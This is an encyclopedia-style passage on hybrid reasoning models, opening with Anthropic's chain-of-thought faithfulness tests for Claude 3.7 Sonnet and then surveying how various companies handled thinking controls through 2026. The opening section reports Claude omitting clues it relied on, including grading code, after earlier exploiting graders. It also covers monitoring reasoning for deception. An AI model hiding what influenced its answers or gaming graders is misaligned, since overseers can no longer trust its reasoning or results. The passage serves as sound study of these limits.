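A score of 1 would mean that Claude always acknowledged the clue. The questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, a broader and generally easier test of academic knowledge. Anthropic used six kinds of clue:

| Clue | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Claude's own previous reply gave the answer | 0.02 | 0.00 |
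| A visual pattern marks correct answers in the examples | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Code for grading the question reveals the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A message offers the answer from unauthorized access | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Claude therefore didn't mention the clue in most of the cases where it had apparently relied on it. Its scores were no better for any clue, and usually worse, on the hard questions in GPQA, where readers most need help checking the answer. The zeros for grading code matter most for safety, because Anthropic had caught Claude exploiting graders in programming tasks, and here Claude never mentioned the code in its reasoning.

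The averages mean little because they weight six very different clues equally and would change with another selection. The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the differences. The example for unauthorized access includes a line saying that Claude can decide whether to use the information, which invites it to discuss that choice. The example that repeats Claude's previous answer includes an instruction not to anchor on it, so acknowledging the clue would mean admitting that it had ignored the instruction.

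Chance may also have lowered the scores. A model can answer the same question differently the second time, and if the new answer happens to match the clue, the test counts the response as unfaithful when it doesn't mention the clue. Anthropic mentions this noise, but its formula does not correct for it.

The test also covers only one way that reasoning can be incomplete. Claude could pick up an answer from a clue without working anything out. In a long calculation, it may need the written steps to reach the result, so they might reflect more accurately how it got there. Anthropic acknowledges that it tried only a few types of clue and problem. It also stresses that not mentioning a clue does not make a model deceptive, since a model may fail to report everything that influenced it.

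The system card gives no scores for standard mode, so it cannot show whether extended thinking made Claude more open about its reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that it might have. The study used similar clues and found that reasoning models acknowledged them significantly more often than ordinary models did. It hypothesizes that training with rule-based rewards encourages faithful reasoning. Claude's low scores are compatible with this finding, because a reasoning model can be more faithful than an ordinary one and still fail to mention most clues.

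This makes a worrying passage in a model's reasoning more informative to anyone monitoring it than the absence of one. Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to search the reasoning from 9,833 prompts for worrying passages. The earlier model flagged deceptive reasoning in 0.37% of them, and about 40% of those cases involved role-play that called for some dishonesty. In others, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was inventing a fact or a source, which a reader could not have learned from the answer alone. The low rate is weaker evidence that Claude seldom deceived users, because the search could find only what Claude had written down.

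## Whether other companies adopted the design, March 2025 to December 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet used one set of weights to produce both quick and reasoned answers, and it let users choose between them. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google, IBM and several Chinese laboratories had offered both kinds of answer under one model name. Other companies also gave users this choice at first, but it later disappeared from the most capable models, including Anthropic's own.

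### OpenAI's router and what replaced it

On 12 February 2025, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company wanted to unify its o-series of reasoning models with its GPT series. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. Altman wanted to build systems that "know when to think for a long time or not". He said that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, and that GPT-5 would incorporate o3, the successor to o1.

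This plan differed from Anthropic's design on both points. A "system" can contain several models, and Altman wanted the system to decide when to reason, whereas Anthropic let the user decide.

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, used separate fast and reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls them gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, and describes a router that sent each request to one of them. Routing depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models by hand. The card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, so the two product lines continued under one name.

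The router's choice affected safety and accuracy as well as speed. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output in 99.5% of cases, compared with 93.4% for gpt-5-main. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access and gpt-5-main answered 46%. A routing mistake could therefore give someone a less accurate model without their knowledge. Altman admitted the day after launch that a fault in the router had made GPT-5 seem much less capable, and within a week ChatGPT let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

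The system card presents the router as temporary and says OpenAI planned to put both abilities into a single model "in the near future". The effort levels in OpenAI's API suggest that this happened in November 2025. The lowest level the first GPT-5 accepted was "minimal", but GPT-5.1 accepted "none" from that month, according to a table that a user posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Developers could then get immediate and reasoned answers from one OpenAI model name, almost nine months after Anthropic had offered this. OpenAI has not said whether the same weights run at every level, and Grok 3 shows that a shared name doesn't prove they do.

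OpenAI later removed the option from its strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as unavailable on GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model of that generation, and tells developers to use "low" instead. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept "none". The middle model, GPT-6 Sol, also does, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. The newest versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also reject it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

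That guide recommends "none" for voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification, where the delay from reasoning outweighs its benefit. Even for urgent tasks on GPT-5.5, it recommends trying "low" first. The models also adjust their reasoning within each level, using fewer tokens on simple tasks, so the effort level now only partly determines how much they reason.

### Google's budgets and levels

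Google came closest to copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 17 April 2025, it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it called its first fully hybrid reasoning model. Developers could turn thinking on or off and set a thinking budget, as they could with Claude.

Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives a budget range of 1 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 0 turning thinking off. If developers set no budget, the model adjusted its thinking automatically, up to 8,192 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no such automatic setting. Google describes the budget as a soft limit that the model may not follow exactly, much like Anthropic's. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro required at least 128 tokens, so in 2025 developers already could not turn thinking off on Google's strongest model.

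Google also soon replaced budgets with thinking_level, which sets the maximum depth of reasoning to one of a few levels (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as relative allowances and does not guarantee token counts. Developers could not turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash had a "minimal" level that behaved like no thinking for most queries, but Google warned that it "does not guarantee that thinking is off".

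Later models lost that level too. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "low" as the lowest setting for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. "Low" is also the lowest setting for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at least for developers who use it through Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. Requests there that set a thinking budget or the "minimal" level return an error, according to Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026).

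Google has also gone back to selling extra reasoning under a separate name. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes Carbon, which became generally available on 10 November 2026, as its sibling Argon "with more thinking", with the same tools, context window and price per token. Carbon also has its own thinking_level setting, so developers choose a model and then a thinking level, which is close to the arrangement Anthropic criticized in 2025.

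### How Qwen trained two modes into one model

Anthropic never explained how it trained Claude's two modes. The best public account of such training comes from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, which released its Qwen3 models in late April 2025 and published the *Qwen3 Technical Report* in May. The two largest models with full training went through four stages after pretraining:

1. **Starting to reason.** Qwen fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science.
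2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practiced on 3,995 problems whose answers software could check. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. **Merging the modes.** Qwen fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoned and direct answers. The model from stage 2 wrote the reasoned ones itself, which helped it keep the ability it had just learned. The direct answers covered a wider range of work, including translation and creative writing.
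4. **General reinforcement learning.** Qwen trained the model on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and obeying the mode switch.

The switch was a short flag in the user's message or the system prompt. In the training examples with direct answers, Qwen kept the thinking section but left it empty. This gave both kinds of response the same format and let developers force a direct answer by inserting the empty section themselves. Some training conversations contained several flags in random positions, and the model learned to follow the latest one.

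Merging also made a thinking budget possible, though Qwen had not trained the model for one. When the reasoning reached the limit, software stopped it and inserted a sentence saying that time was short and the model had to answer now. The model then answered from its unfinished reasoning. This method can enforce a limit exactly, unlike putting a number in a system prompt.

For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the report gives scores after each of the last three stages, in percent:

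| Test | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 |

The model gained a usable direct mode and became much better at following instructions, but lost 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in programming. On an internal test of whether it obeyed the mode switch, it scored 88.7% after stage 3 and 98.9% after stage 4, so fine-tuning alone had not made the switch reliable.

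Qwen attributes the losses to training on a broader range of tasks and says it accepted them for the sake of versatility. The report doesn't compare the model with one that received the same general training but always reasoned, so its results can't show how much of the losses came from the second mode itself.

### Why Qwen split its models again

On 21 July 2025 Qwen announced that, after talking with users, it would stop using the hybrid mode and train separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models to get the best quality from each. The replacements for its largest model scored higher on the 2025 AIME. The Instruct model solved 70.3% of the problems, compared with 24.7% for the hybrid with thinking off, and the Thinking model solved 92.3%, compared with 81.5% for the hybrid with thinking on.

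These gains are weaker evidence against hybrids than they look, because Qwen had three more months to improve its data and methods and did not publish a hybrid trained with the same improvements. A model without a thinking mode can also write out long calculations in its answer, which raises its mathematics score but loses some of the speed that direct answers are meant to provide.

A month after Qwen's announcement, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek took a different approach and merged its ordinary and reasoning lines in DeepSeek-V3.1. The same weights ran in both modes. Users chose the mode with a "DeepThink" button, while developers still used a separate model name for each mode. Qwen returned to the combined design with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Those models reason by default, and developers can turn reasoning off with a setting, but Qwen dropped the flags that users could type into their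 messages.

IBM also kept thinking and direct answers in a single model after its early work on Granite 3.2. *Granite 4.2* describes models with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters that have a full thinking mode, a direct mode and a low-effort mode for simpler questions. Full thinking is the default. In IBM's example of the direct mode, the output begins with an empty thinking section, the format Qwen3 also used.

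A hybrid model also has to keep its two modes separate. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that the separation was only partial, because models often continued to reason in the answer after users had turned reasoning off. On the MATH-500 test, a model with standard hybrid training wrote an average of 1,085 tokens per problem with reasoning off, and used words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", 5,917 times in total. An improved training recipe cut the average length to 585 tokens and the count to 522 without lowering accuracy in either mode.

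That recipe included teaching reasoning first and adding direct answers afterwards, the order Qwen had used. It also drew the reasoned and direct examples from different questions, and used somewhat more direct examples than reasoned ones. Leakage of this kind is therefore at least partly a training problem that developers can reduce. It also affects commercial models. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text with its reasoning budget set to zero, in which case customers pay for and wait for tokens they tried to turn off.

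### How Anthropic moved the decision to the model

Anthropic had always meant the user's switch to be temporary. Dianne Penn, who led product work for the company's research, said at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that "the model itself should recognize when a problem requires more intensive thinking", according to SiliconANGLE. Users would then no longer have to select a mode.

Anthropic put this into practice with adaptive thinking, which first appeared in Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For each request, the model determines whether reasoning would improve the answer and how much is needed. Within the same conversation, it may answer a simple factual question directly and analyze a difficult bug at length. Developers set an effort level instead of a thinking budget. According to Anthropic, Claude always thinks at the two highest levels, "xhigh" and "max", and almost always at the default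 level, "high". It may skip thinking on simple questions at "medium" and does so more readily at "low".

With adaptive thinking, Anthropic's system writes the effort level into the prompt, as it did with the thinking budget, so changing the level means reprocessing cached text. Developers can also influence how much the model thinks by adding an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message. Anthropic warns that this is less reliable than lowering the effort level, and that less thinking may make answers worse.

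Anthropic removed the older controls in steps, as a table in its *Thinking* shows. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts a token budget and rejects adaptive thinking. Opus 4.6 accepts both but marks the budget as deprecated. From Opus 4.7 on, a request with a budget returns an error, except with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer in the table. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers that it would retire the model from its API on 19 February 2026, five days before the first anniversary of its launch.

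Developers can no longer turn off thinking on Anthropic's strongest models either. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable it, though both can skip it on their own for simple prompts. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, developers can turn off the thinking before an answer, but only at "high" effort or below, and the model still writes progress updates between tool calls. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model, can run without thinking at the same effort levels.

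Anthropic does not explain why it removed the switch, but its warnings about models that still have one suggest that it did so because tool calls are less reliable with thinking off. With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, which the developer's software may not recognize. Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call when the developer also asks for output in a particular data format. These mistakes matter more now that customers use the models mainly as agents, since one failed call can derail a long task.

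Developers can therefore encourage Opus 5.5 to answer directly but cannot guarantee that it will. This is probably an improvement for most users, who no longer have to guess which questions are hard. Developers who need predictable response times lose more, and may have to use a smaller model to get them.

### The end of visible reasoning

Anthropic also withdrew the raw chain of thought, which it had shown with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting with the Claude 4 models in May 2025, it instead returned summaries written by a separate model, which it says is to prevent misuse. No setting now returns the original text. On recent models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Several of these models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer, and Anthropic labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

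Customers still pay for every hidden token. In a sample billing record from Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens (about 90%) were used for thinking. The response includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which Claude can continue from later but the customer can't read.

OpenAI had hidden its models' reasoning from the start, so the two companies ended up in much the same position. A summary is less useful than the full reasoning for checking an answer, because it may leave out the step that was wrong, and the reader can't compare it with the original.

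### Adoption and influence

Many companies released hybrid models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that order does not show that they took the idea from Anthropic. IBM's Granite preview and Altman's plan for OpenAI both came before Anthropic's launch. OpenAI first carried out its plan with a router, which Anthropic had not used. Qwen and DeepSeek had an earlier Chinese example in InternLM3.

Google is the company most plausibly influenced by Anthropic's design. Within two months of Anthropic's launch, it had adopted the word "hybrid", a switch to turn reasoning off and a token budget, a combination that no model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet had offered. But the evidence is circumstantial. Google had been testing a separate thinking model since December 2024, and a token limit is an obvious control for a service that charges by the token.

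The companies also faced the same problems, since reasoning was expensive and customers disliked choosing between models. That alone could have led them to similar designs. It may explain why Altman and Penn, within two weeks of each other, described nearly the same goal of a system that could determine when reasoning was needed.

### Who can still turn reasoning off

By December 2026, whether users had a switch depended more on the size of the model than on the company that made it. The table shows what developers can do with current models:

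| Model | Developer | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | No, but the model may skip it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No, but the model may skip it |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Only before the answer, at "high" effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Yes, at "high" effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | No |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | No |
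| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (through Firebase) | Google | No |
| Granite 4.2 | IBM | Yes |
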